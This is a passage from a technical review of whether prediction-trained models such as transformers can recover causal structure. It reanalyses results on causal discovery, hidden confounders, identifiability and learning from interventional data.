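The transformer was compared with established methods. PCMCI tests whether two variables remain dependent given others, here using a linear test. DYNOTEARS fits linear equations while penalising complexity, and VAR-LiNGAM fits linear equations assuming that the noise is not Gaussian.

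| Simulated system | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Linear, effects up to 50 steps later | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Neural-network equations, noise added at the end | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
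| Neural-network equations, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Linear, ten successive graphs | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

In linear systems, the transformer roughly matches the best linear methods. Its advantage is clearest in large nonlinear systems, although it still misses many arrows there. When the graph changes over time, more data improves its accuracy. With five successive graphs, F1 rose from 0.30 at 50,000 steps to 0.50 at a million. A million steps were still not enough to recover ten graphs accurately, as the last row of the table shows.

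The comparison with PCMCI is less informative than it looks, because PCMCI's low scores reflect its significance cutoff at least as much as its ability to tell causes from other variables. In the linear systems, PCMCI found every real arrow and lost points only for false ones. With 100 variables and 5 past steps, there were 50,000 candidate arrows and PCMCI made 2,500 errors, exactly 5 per cent. With effects up to 50 steps later, there were 5,000 candidates and about 249 errors. Testing every candidate at a 5 per cent significance level should produce about this many false alarms, and a stricter level would remove most of them. The transformer kept three arrows per variable, which was the average in the simulator.

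### Simulations with hidden variables

Wang and colleagues also hid some variables, which is relevant to A1. The transformer's F1 fell from 0.95 with no hidden variables to 0.60 with ten. They conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links when there are hidden variables. Judging by the counts behind the scores, however, this experiment seems to provide little evidence about the transformer either way.

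| Hidden variables | Real arrows between recorded variables | False arrows, transformer | False arrows, PCMCI | F1, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 3 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 23 | 7 | 31 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 13 | 17 | 53 | 0.60 |

The transformer's recall was 1.00 throughout, so every real arrow remained among the three highest-scoring candidates for its target. But the method kept 30 arrows each time, while the number of real arrows fell from about 27 to 13. With 13 real arrows, 17 of the 30 had to be false whatever the forecaster had learned, so the drop in F1 follows from the fixed cutoff. Measuring the effect of hidden causes would have required adjusting k or comparing the scores of false arrows directly.

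PCMCI provides better evidence because the number of arrows it keeps is not fixed in advance. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent accounts for about 24 false arrows in every row. PCMCI reported 25 with no hidden variables and 53 with ten. This increase is expected when recorded variables carry information about hidden causes. DYNOTEARS, which discards weak links, reported no false arrows, so the spurious links in these simulations may have been weaker than the real ones, though this may not hold elsewhere.

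As a remedy, Wang and colleagues passed the transformer's graph to a version of PCMCI designed for hidden variables, which raised accuracy considerably. The transformer narrows the search, and the second algorithm identifies which links could come from a hidden cause.

### Event logs and the link between loss and error

Wang and colleagues study numerical series, but many records are sequences of discrete events, such as the fault codes a car logs before a breakdown. *TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) proposes a way to extract a causal graph, without further training, from any autoregressive model trained on such sequences. Math and Lienhart presented a later version, *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

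TRACE compares the model's probability for an event with and without an earlier event in its input. The difference, averaged over possible histories, gives the conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing the earlier event can lower the log loss on the later one. TRACE replaces any events between the two with random ones, so that influence passing through them does not count as direct. It draws an arrow if the result exceeds a threshold.

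Math and Lienhart prove a bound that links this estimate to the model's training loss. Let ε be the model's excess log loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest attainable one. With δ = √(ε/2), and with h(q) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability q, the error in the estimated information is at most

2δ ln 2 + 2(1 + δ) h(δ/(1 + δ))

The bound approaches zero as ε does, so Math and Lienhart conclude that "the causal identification error vanishes" as the model improves. A follow-up paper, *SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026), goes further and describes every leading language model's checkpoint as "for free, a causal discovery engine".

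The bound is too loose to explain the experiments. At ε = 0.05, the level that Math and Lienhart report for their main simulation, the bound is 1.14 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A yes-or-no event can carry at most 0.69 nats, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible value. Their guarantee also requires each real link to carry more than twice the bound, which is impossible until ε falls to about 0.002. In practice, they used a threshold of 0.00003 nats. SEQ2CAUSE has a tighter version of the bound that counts only the model's error on the event in question. However, nobody can calculate ε exactly for real logs, because the lowest attainable loss is unknown.

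A tighter bound would still only limit the error in a statistical estimate. To interpret the result causally, both papers assume no hidden confounders. In the earlier example with binary X and Y and a hidden Z, X carries 0.22 nats of information about Y. As a model improves, TRACE's estimate approaches 0.22, and TRACE becomes more likely to draw a false causal arrow between X and Y.

TRACE performed well in simulations that satisfy this assumption. With 1,000 event types and sequences of 64 events, it reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a version of Granger causality that used the same trained model and 0.50 for attention weights. Its precision stayed above 0.8 when the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the history with random events, and it tolerated the loss of up to a fifth of the time steps. Removing time steps can hide a step in a causal chain, but it does not simulate a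 common cause that is missing from every sequence.

Combining many sequences into one graph was harder. Small errors in the model's probabilities added up over thousands of sequences until almost every pair of events appeared linked. In SEQ2CAUSE's simulations, precision was only 4 per cent. After Math raised the threshold to allow for the model's error, precision rose to 82 per cent, with a recall of 55 per cent.

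The TRACE paper shows an example graph for real vehicles, with 29,100 possible event types, but gives no score. SEQ2CAUSE reports scores for the related task of finding which fault codes cause each of 474 types of failure. Measured against causes listed by experts, its F1 was 0.46 for single sequences and 0.57 across the dataset. TF-IDF, a word-frequency measure from text search, scored 0.26. Five established causal algorithms did not finish within three days.

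These scores show that the model's probabilities contain more information about the experts' lists than frequencies do. Some lists were incomplete, so the real precision may be higher. But the lists come from the experts' judgement rather than from interventions, so the score also goes up when the experts and the model both mistake an early symptom for a cause.

### What "causal" means in related work

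Some other studies cited in support of this view use "causal" in a narrower sense.

Nichani, Damian and Lee gave an early theoretical result in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024). In their simulated sequences, each position depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the rule for getting from parent to child changes. They proved that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer makes the first layer attend from each position to its parent. The gradient reflects how much information positions carry about each other, and a position shares more information with its parent than with more distant ancestors. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) is aimed at the same goal for more general graphs. "Causal structure" here means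 the dependencies that the researchers built into the generator. No hidden variable offers another explanation for those dependencies, so the proof explains how training finds a structure that the data already determine.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, ask whether language models learn the statistical properties that causal discovery needs. They trained transformers on mixtures of Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. The models learned which tokens are independent of which others, given the rest, by ranking the possible continuations correctly rather than by matching their exact probabilities. "Causal" here means that one token depends on another. The result is encouraging for methods that need only a ranking, but less so for TRACE, whose guarantee depends on accurate probabilities.

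Rohekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, studied a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. They used its attention weights to infer a graph of which earlier moves each move directly depends on, and treated those earlier moves as its causes. They also calculated how confident one could be in each graph. The model had trained on games that people played to win, and the researchers tested it on sequences of random legal moves. It was more likely to produce a legal next move when confidence in the graph was high. This suggests that the graphs capture something useful about the model, but it does not show that they match the rules of Othello.

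### A critical test

*Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (Lade, Jasti and colleagues, 2026) reports an initial result in favour of this view. The researchers trained Mamba, a type of state-space model (a network that carries a running summary of the past), to predict the next step of several series. They then multiplied the matrix of weights that reads the input by the matrix that produces the output. The product has one number for each pair of variables, and its large entries seemed to match the causal graph. Early experiments also suggested that the method benefited especially from interventional data. The researchers then tested their finding with five controls.

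The first experiments varied the architecture. A linear bottleneck, which compresses the input and expands it again without any nonlinear step, matched or beat Mamba on all six simulated datasets, so recovering the graph did not depend on Mamba's more elaborate design. On a random linear system with ten variables, the linear model had an AUROC of 0.99 and Mamba 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. On a small chaotic system, the linear model scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.52.

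The second control was Lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The bottleneck recovered the graph better than Lasso and three other tuned regressions in 6 of 48 runs, and forecast better in none. The broader view is about models that forecast well. The result is weaker evidence against that view because a model that forecasts worse than a linear regression may have learned too little.

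For the third control, the researchers used datasets that did not come from their own generators. On Lorenz-96, a simulated system in which each variable depends on a few neighbours, the Mamba readout reached an AUROC of 0.722, against 0.986 for PCMCI and 0.979 for ordinary Granger causality. On a dataset of climate indices, the ranking of methods was sensitive to the reference graph, which first included arrows between two indices that measure the same Pacific oscillation with opposite signs. When the researchers removed these arrows, Granger causality dropped from first place to last and the Mamba readout rose from fourth to first.

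The last two controls tested the apparent benefit of interventions. The original comparison had added interventional data to the observational data, which also made the dataset larger. At matched sample size, most of the advantage disappeared. Much of the rest came from an unusual procedure that replaced a variable with fresh random values at every step. When the researchers held variables at a constant value, as in do(X=x), only 3 of 12 settings showed a significant advantage, and its average size was 0.002. The fifth control applied the random procedure to classical methods at matched sample size, and ordinary Granger causality gained at least as much as the bottleneck.

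The bottleneck kept some modest advantages. In one setting with mildly nonlinear data, it beat the best tuned regression by 0.12 in AUROC, and it made better use of additional observations than Lasso did. Lade and colleagues do not propose the bottleneck as a causal discovery method.

### Does the criticism apply to gradients?

The controls tested a readout from weights, whereas Wang and colleagues use gradients. In a linear network, the two are nearly the same, because the product of the weight matrices is the gradient of the forecast. The linear bottleneck's good results on linear data therefore agree with what Wang and colleagues would predict.

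In Mamba, the product of the first and last matrices can differ widely from what the whole network computes, because it leaves out everything in between, including how the network uses older steps. A low score could therefore mean that Mamba did not learn the causal structure, or that it did and the readout missed it. Gradients would help distinguish these explanations because they pass through the whole network.

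No published study appears to have applied the five controls to the gradient method of Wang and colleagues. The closest outside check is a baseline in the TRACE paper that multiplied inputs by their gradients in a transformer trained on event sequences. It reached an F1 of 0.67 and a precision of 0.51, well below TRACE on the same data. However, the baseline used ordinary gradients, without Wang and colleagues' modifications.

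Wang and colleagues tested their method on CausalTime, a benchmark based on air-quality, traffic and medical data. They measured AUROC, which doesn't require choosing k. The transformer scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72, compared with 0.53, 0.54 and 0.70 for PCMCI. A small feedforward network with the same gradient readout beat the transformer on the air-quality data (0.91) and the medical data (0.87), consistent with the first control. For this test, they used a one-layer transformer and added a penalty that encouraged sparse gradients, so it wasn't trained on next-step prediction alone.

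Comparing the gradient method with tuned Lasso and PCMCI on Lorenz-96 would show whether it estimates dependencies better than these simpler methods. The comparison would not test A1, because none of the five controls introduces a hidden common cause. Testing A1 would require a simulator in which a persistent hidden variable drives several series at an adjustable strength while the number of real causal arrows stays fixed.

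## The view that prediction alone cannot separate cause from correlation

Wang and colleagues have to rule out most persistent hidden causes by assumption in order to recover causes from forecasts. The opposing view holds that such causes are everywhere, so a model that learns to predict will use the correlations they create, and neither more data nor a bigger network will prevent this. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states this view very strongly. It counts nearly all current language models among the systems that learn only from observational data, and describes such systems as "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", the level of association in Pearl's hierarchy.

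The proof by Bareinboim and colleagues concerns purely observational data, so it applies to a language model only to the extent that the model's training text is a passive record of the topic.

### Shorts and ice cream

One version of the argument is directed at scaling, which means training ever larger networks on ever larger fixed datasets. People tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. In a dataset that omits the weather, wearing shorts therefore predicts buying ice cream, although putting someone in shorts would not make them want any. The correlation also varies with the local climate.

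Suppose that on sunny days 80 per cent of people wear shorts and 60 per cent buy ice cream. On cloudy days, 20 per cent wear shorts and 10 per cent buy ice cream. Given the weather, the two choices are independent. The sun shines on 90 per cent of days in Town A and 10 per cent in Town B, and the dataset has the same number of records from each town.

| Share who buy ice cream | Town A | Town B | Both towns pooled |
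|---|---|---|---|
| Among people who chose shorts | 59% | 25% | 50% |
| Among people who did not | 45% | 11% | 20% |
| If everyone, or nobody, had to wear shorts | 55% | 15% | 35% |

A model that sees only clothing and purchases minimises its log loss by forecasting 50 per cent for anyone in shorts. That is too low for Town A and twice the true rate of 25 per cent in Town B. A million more records from the same mix would only bring the estimate closer to 50 per cent. Collecting most of the data in Town B brings the forecast closer to that town's rate, but it is still 33 per cent when 90 per cent of the records come from there.

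If each record named the town, the model could learn a separate relation for each town and forecast correctly. But naming the town is not equivalent here to recording the hidden cause, though proponents of the argument tend to treat it that way. In Town B, the model would still learn that people in shorts buy ice cream more than twice as often as others. An ice cream seller who took this for an effect of shorts might give shorts away and sell no more ice cream. Only a record of the weather would correct both the forecasts and the causal error.

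The last step of the argument is that when people make decisions with a model trained on fixed data, those decisions can break the correlations the model relies on. Proponents think the biggest open question is whether fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on targeted data, could fix this.

### Replies to the argument

*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, an online response, argues that a deep network could infer a hidden cause like the weather from its many signs, such as shorts, sunscreen and ice cream.

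This reply is somewhat convincing for autoregressive models, because they read a long context before each prediction. Suppose a model reads ten records from different days in one unnamed town, and three of them mention shorts. Shorts appear in 74 per cent of records from Town A and 26 per cent from Town B, so the odds are about 66 to 1 in favour of Town B. The model's best forecast for the next person in shorts then drops from 50 to 27 per cent, close to the correct 25.

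Proponents answered that a model could hypothesise about hidden variables but could never know which hypotheses were right without environment labels or interventional data. This claim is too strong for forecasting, since the ten records were enough to identify the town almost perfectly without a label. Whether it holds for causal questions depends on what one is willing to assume. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) treats hidden confounding as a problem of separating mixtures, which here would mean sorting the records into sunny and cloudy days.

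Counting unknowns suggests when that can work. A table of shorts and ice cream contains three independent frequencies. An explanation with hidden weather and a possible effect of shorts on ice cream has seven unknowns, so the data can't determine them. If the records also list sunscreen and sunglasses, there are 15 frequencies and 11 unknowns, and the data generally determine the effect of shorts. But this assumes that sunscreen and sunglasses are related to each other and to the other items only through the weather. If buying sunscreen reminded people to buy sunglasses, the method could sort the days wrongly.

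Another reply is that the training data contain more than observations. Text is full of explanations, scientific papers and arguments about what causes what. Most people learned that the moon causes tides by reading or hearing it, not by experiment, and learning the same thing would help a model predict such text. Proponents of the view that prediction is not enough agreed that models would probably learn to imitate causal talk and that this takes some causal reasoning. They doubted that models would do it robustly, or that a model's internal reasoning would draw on the knowledge it can state. The impossibility proof does not support them on this point, because a published clinical trial contains interventional information even for a reader who has never run a trial.

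A third reply is that lower log loss means better compression, and an accurate causal account may compress the data better than a long list of local correlations. With 1,000 towns, a separate table of shorts and ice cream for each town takes 3,000 numbers. A model with a hidden weather variable needs only 1,004: one for each town's climate and four for how people behave in sun and cloud. If so, training will not leave a model with the confused relation when a better one is available. Proponents called the idea speculative without dismissing it. The reply is plausible where, as in this example, behaviour is stable and only the climate varies. It fails when several causal accounts compress the data equally well.

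### Identical records, different causes

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) constructs such cases and measures how much information the data lack. For example, ten lights might always be all on or all off, each half of the time. One light switches at random, each of the others copies one other light, and every chain of copying leads back to the random one. All 10⁹ possible wirings produce the same record. The record has a very short description, but specifying the wiring takes about 30 more bits. If someone turns one light off by hand, the lights downstream of it also go off and the rest keep switching, so doing this for each light in turn reveals the wiring.

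Knowing the time order narrows the possible wirings but does not identify the right one. If the lights respond one after another in a known order, each can copy only an earlier one, so the number of possible wirings falls from a billion to 362,880.

In another of Emadi's constructions, knowing the order is no help. A master light controls ten lights in a first row. Each of ten lights in a second row turns on only if the master and a secret selection of first-row lights are on. The 100 possible wires between the rows allow 2¹⁰⁰ wirings, all of which produce the same passive data. Emadi proves that if the wiring is random, a learner with only passive data, no matter how much, has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting all the effects right. Ten experiments are enough, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. Each experiment switches off a different first-row light for long enough to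 measure how often every other light is on.

These lights copy each other perfectly, so most combinations of on and off never occur. Emadi also shows that when every combination occurs at least sometimes, the observational data determine the effect of every intervention, provided there are no hidden common causes and the causal graph is known. Knowing only the time order, rather than the full graph, is also enough, because a graph with an arrow from every earlier variable to every later one gives the same answers. This agrees with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, which also requires the past values to vary freely.

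Hidden common causes bring the ambiguity back. In another construction by Emadi, every combination of values is equally common and the analyst knows which pairs of variables share a hidden cause, yet one bit about how each pair responds to intervention remains undetermined. The two views are therefore mathematically compatible, but they differ over how often an important cause is missing from the data.

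Missing causal knowledge matters most when someone has to choose an action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes a set of environments that produce identical records but reward different actions. Any policy learned from the records alone has a worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) of at least 1/4, and one well-chosen intervention reduces that regret to zero. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents made of several modules, where an error about one action's effect can spread to other modules.

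*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) compares interventional and observational data for recovering a seven-variable causal graph from small images of a domino scene. With 1,800 to 3,600 new intervention records, the method found the correct graph in all three runs. With the same number of additional observations, it left six edges without a direction instead of giving them wrong ones.

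Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, claim to prove a related limit for language models, but their evidence is weak. Their theorem covers in-context learning and fine-tuning that barely changes the network's weights, but not pretraining. Their leading example contrasts the chain V1 → V2 → V3 with the fork V1 ← V2 → V3. Both graphs imply the same independences, yet they write that passive data could in principle distinguish the two. The "interventions" in their proposed remedy are questions to a language model about what would happen, so they add no data about the system. In their extended benchmark the correct answer is always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent.

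### Liu's predictive-causal gap

The problems so far come from unrecorded causes or from variables that never vary separately. Liu (2026) argues more broadly in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* that prediction can favour the wrong variables even when the model has data on every variable.

Liu divides the variables into a "system" s, which the modeller cares about, and an "environment" e, which is everything else. An encoder combines them into a single number y = w₁s + w₂e, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. A predictor forecasts the next value of y from the current one, and training chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. Liu regards the encoder that reads only s as the causal one. The main counterexample is:

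next s = 0.05s − 0.90e + noise of variance 0.05

next e = 0.98e + noise of variance 0.10

| Encoder | Variance of y | Forecast error | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| s only | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92% |
| e only | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Lowest error (0.72s + 0.69e) | 0.074 | 0.074 | under 1% |

The third encoder has the lowest error because its output, which is also its prediction target, hardly changes. In this system s is usually close to −e, so adding them in nearly equal parts cancels most of the movement and leaves mainly noise. The encoder also gives slightly more weight to s than to e, which contradicts the wording of Liu's theorem that every optimal encoder leans towards the environment.

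Liu extends the conclusion to language models because their loss also does not separate the system from its environment. But the counterexample depends on letting the encoder determine its own prediction target. A next-token model cannot do this because it has to assign a probability to whichever token comes next, and a nearly constant internal summary would raise its loss.

Calling the s-only encoder "causal" is also misleading. In these equations, e is a direct cause of the next s, and its coefficient is 18 times that of the current s. Liu finds that the best single number for forecasting s is almost entirely e, and presents this as the failure "in its sharpest form". A model that relies on e to forecast s is correct by the usual definition of a cause, because changing e would change s.

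Liu also trained small neural encoders on 539 versions of the system, five times each. Causal fidelity, the share of an encoder's sensitivity that goes to s, averaged 0.49. It fell below 0.30 in 0.6 per cent of runs and exceeded 0.70 in 2.5 per cent. Liu concludes that the encoders track the environment, but a fidelity of 0.5 means equal sensitivity to both variables, and untrained networks with random weights would average 0.5 by symmetry. The trained networks' error was 99.3 per cent lower than that of the best linear encoder. Liu mentions no constraint on the size of the networks' outputs, so they may have achieved this by shrinking y towards a constant.

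With 100 environment variables, the best linear encoder's fidelity was close to zero. Liu describes this as the problem intensifying with scale, meaning the number of variables, not the size of the model. Liu's figures imply that the best encoder's error stayed near 0.10 with both 10 and 100 environment variables. The gap grew because s became harder to forecast from its own past as more variables influenced it.

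The last experiment used recurrent networks and a nonlinear oscillator s that responds to e. Some networks learned to forecast both s and e, and others only s. Liu then made e decay three times as fast and doubled the size of its random shocks. The median error rose by a factor of 1.82 for networks that forecast both and stayed the same (a factor of 1.00) for those that forecast only s. Liu interprets the difference as fragility in the networks that forecast both.

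A perfect forecaster would show almost the same difference. In Liu's units, the unpredictable noise has variance 0.09 in s and 0.04 in e. Doubling the shocks raises the variance in e to 0.16, so the smallest possible error for both variables together rises from 0.13 to 0.25, a factor of 1.92. The smallest possible error for s alone does not change, so a fair test would score both groups on s.

Liu also compared how strongly the networks' hidden units correlated with each variable. The correlation with the environment was stronger in 55 per cent of the networks that forecast both variables and 24 per cent of those that forecast only s. But the margin reached 5 per cent in only one of the 51 networks in the first group and none of the 49 in the second.

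These objections do not refute the narrower point that a model too small to represent everything will use its capacity for whatever lowers its loss most, which may not be what its users care about. This is a problem of relevance, and it can arise even if every relation the model learns is causal.

### Forecasting with limited data

Even when every cause is recorded, the best inputs for a forecast may not be the true causes, because the forecaster has to estimate their effects from a limited sample. In a linear system with independent inputs and noise, all of variance 1, including a cause with a coefficient of 0.1 reduces the squared error by 0.01, but estimating that coefficient from n records adds about 1/n. With fewer than about 100 records, the forecast is better on average without that cause.

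A variable with no effect can also be a better input than the causes themselves. Suppose there are 25 such causes, and each record also contains an index that equals their sum but influences nothing. With 100 records, using all 25 causes removes 0.25 from the error but adds 0.25 in estimation error, so predictions don't improve. Using the index removes the same 0.25 and adds only 0.01.

In *Causal Local States*, Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) selected inputs by forecasting performance and compared them with the true causes. They used Lorenz-96, the simulated system on which Lade and colleagues tested their readout, with 40 variables arranged in a ring. Each variable's equation contains three others. The method ranked candidate inputs, kept the smallest set that forecast nearly as well as possible, and then dropped inputs whose removal worsened the forecast only slightly. It kept every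 true cause but ended with 8.25 inputs per variable on average. Most of the extra inputs were close neighbours on the ring.

Forecasts stayed accurate for 5.31 Lyapunov times with the selected inputs and 5.18 with the true causes. A Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so the extra inputs had no measurable effect on accuracy. Braun and colleagues suggest that these inputs were selected because neighbours carry indirect information about a variable's future, but acknowledge that mild overfitting might also explain them. The time between readings may contribute too, since influence can pass through several neighbours before the next reading.

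In a simulation of the British power grid, one forecaster stayed accurate for a median of 601 steps when it used the true connections and 140 when it used the connections it had selected itself. Another forecaster, whose equations suited the grid better, recovered 96 per cent of the true connections, and its forecasts were about as good as with the true connections. So how closely the selected inputs match the causes depends partly on how well the forecaster's equations suit the system.

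Small samples also weaken Wang and colleagues' assumption of faithfulness, because causal influences that nearly cancel can appear to cancel exactly. With 1,000 records, a correlation below about 0.06 is hard to distinguish from zero. *Since Faithfulness Fails*, an evaluation of neural methods for causal discovery, found that faithfulness is likely to fail at any reasonable dataset size. It also found that unavoidable errors in estimating likelihoods can hide the true graph even when the graph is small and the sample fairly large.

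## The view that the training data decide

Suppose someone logs the experiments that reveal the wiring of Emadi's lights. Anyone who reads the log can work out the wiring as well as the experimenter can, and in principle so can a network trained on it. The log is passive data, because the reader receives it without acting, but it isn't observational data, because the experimenter was disturbing the system. The impossibility results therefore don't apply to it, since they cover only observational data.

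A model can predict the next step better by learning the difference between causes and correlations. Suppose half of the treated patients in a set of records come from the hospital in the earlier example, where physicians decided who got the drug, half come from a trial that gave it to everyone, and each record states which. The best forecast of survival is then 0.74 after "the physician prescribed the drug" and 0.25 after "the trial assigned the drug". A model that distinguishes the two has an average log loss of 0.57 on the outcome, compared with 0.69 for a model that forecasts 0.50 for everybody. The model therefore has to learn the causal effect to reach the lower loss, even though it never treats anyone.

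Pearl has accepted part of this argument. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had had to reconsider his proof because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had described to ChatGPT a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot when the captain signals, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner. But Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

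*Causal Parrots* raises a similar objection. It conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly when their training text contained the relevant causal facts, which they then repeat. Researchers can test this by asking models questions whose answers were not in that text.

### Learning from someone else's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with simulated agents in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects on the others, and then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. The agent learned only by predicting the expert's actions.

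In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test episodes, setting D was the best way to raise E. After running its own experiments, the agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those made by simple rules such as following correlations or repeating the experiment that had raised the target most. The agent could not have memorised that D affects E, so it had learned a procedure for finding out. The procedure requires the agent to intervene at test time, because watching alone was not enough.

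In a second experiment, agents earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so they could not tell from the rewards, however many they saw, which property mattered. The agents also learned to predict short explanations of the rewards. In a test that separated the three properties, agents trained on explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. These agents differed only in the explanations they were trained on, so the explanations determined which rule they learned.

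Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples of experiments in which two of the three properties mattered, and the new case depended on the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

### A language made of causal models

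Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether next-token prediction can produce an internal causal model. They used an artificial language to write training text about structural causal models, each with four variables, V1 to V4. Every variable is the sum of a constant, contributions from lower-numbered variables, and Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The four constants and the weights of the six possible arrows between variables can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models. Each model has a four-letter name.

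Take a causal model named K D W P with these equations:

V1 = noise

V2 = V1 + noise

V3 = 1 − V2 + noise

V4 = V3 + noise

A training string about it could be:

`DATA K D W P DO V2 3.0 V4 -1.9 V1 0.2 V2 3.0 V3 -2.1`

Here someone has set V2 to 3.0. V3 is therefore near 1 − 3 = −2, and V4 changes with V3. V1 stays near 0 because V2 does not affect it. DATA strings contain up to two such interventions and one noisy sample of the results.

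The second type of string contains a counterfactual question and its exact answer. For example:

`INFERENCE K D W P OBS V1 1.0 OBS V2 2.5 DO V1 -2.0 V3`

In words, the question is what V3 would have been if V1 had been −2.0, given that V1 was 1.0 and V2 was 2.5. The observations imply that the noise in V2 was 1.5. With the same noise and V1 at −2.0, V2 would have been −0.5 and V3 would have been 1.5 on average. The noise in V3 is unknown, so the correct continuation is "1.5 0.3", a mean and a standard deviation. Ignoring the observations would give a mean of 3.0.

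Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, the training set contained only DATA strings, about 3,000 for each. For the other 58,049, it also contained questions with answers.

On questions about the 1,000 held-out models, the network's average error in the mean was 0.016, compared with 2.24 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. The error on the other models was almost the same, at 0.017. The network had never seen answers to counterfactual questions about the held-out models, so it could not have recited them. It had to learn the models' structure from the DATA strings and apply a method of inference learned from other models. Pearl doubted that ChatGPT was capable of this kind of transfer.

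The researchers then trained linear decoders to read the ten weights from the network's activations at the last letter of a model's name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. At layer 7, the decoders were right 100 per cent of the time for the constant in V1, 76 per cent for the arrow from V1 to V2 and 50 per cent for the constant in V4. The network's answers were much more accurate than that, so it must also store or compute the weights in ways that these decoders miss. The decoders covered only causal models with both types of string, so we can't tell from them how the network represents the held-out models.

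Editing the activations gave stronger evidence. In one example, the researchers changed the activations at layer 3 until the linear decoder for the arrow from V1 to V2 gave 1 instead of 0. The network's answers then changed to the correct ones for the altered causal model, which suggests that it uses this representation to compute them. The edit's success is a little surprising, since that decoder was right only 40 per cent of the time at layer 3.

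These results refute the claim that a network trained on prediction can never go beyond association. They are less informative about how much the interventions contributed. Arrows always run from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, and there are no hidden common causes, so an analyst who knew this could recover every weight by regression from observational records alone. A harder version would add hidden common causes, so that the true effects could be recovered only from the interventional strings. The network could also learn counterfactual inference from examples in tens of thousands of other causal models.

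### How much the training format gives away

In Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, the network learned about each causal model over thousands of strings. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) asked whether a network can do something similar within a single prompt. Each prompt lists pairs of numbers generated by y = βx + u, where u is noise, and the network has to predict what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 1, y = 2.3. The noise was 0.3, so with x = 4, y would have been 8.3. The network has to estimate β from the list and carry over the noise from the chosen pair.

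The error depended heavily on the variety of the training data, which Miller and colleagues measured by the effective number of different parameter settings behind the training sequences. The error fell as this number rose, even on test prompts whose settings came from a different distribution.

Depth also helped. A network with one attention head in each of eight layers did better than one with all eight heads in a single layer, probably because the task requires copying several values and then combining them. Transformers with only attention layers learned the task, but those without attention could do no better than guessing the average because they could not read the earlier pairs. Three types of recurrent network, which carry a running memory instead of using attention, also learned the task but needed more examples. On simulated populations of predators and prey, a simple recurrent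 network had the lowest error, although the differences between designs were within the margin of uncertainty.

In Miller and colleagues' training format, x always came before y and always caused it, so the order revealed the causal direction. They also trained the network only on its error in the counterfactual answer, not on predicting every step.

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) stated the whole causal graph in words. A typical training example is "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." They trained a network with 67 million parameters on 175,000 examples about chains of three to six variables. They then tested it on longer chains with shuffled sentences and some arrows reversed.

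More varied training data again improved accuracy. With nine variables, a network trained only on one-way chains was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reversing some arrows in the training examples raised accuracy to 76 per cent. GPT-4 scored 90 per cent without any examples, and Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the rule from similar demonstrations on the web.

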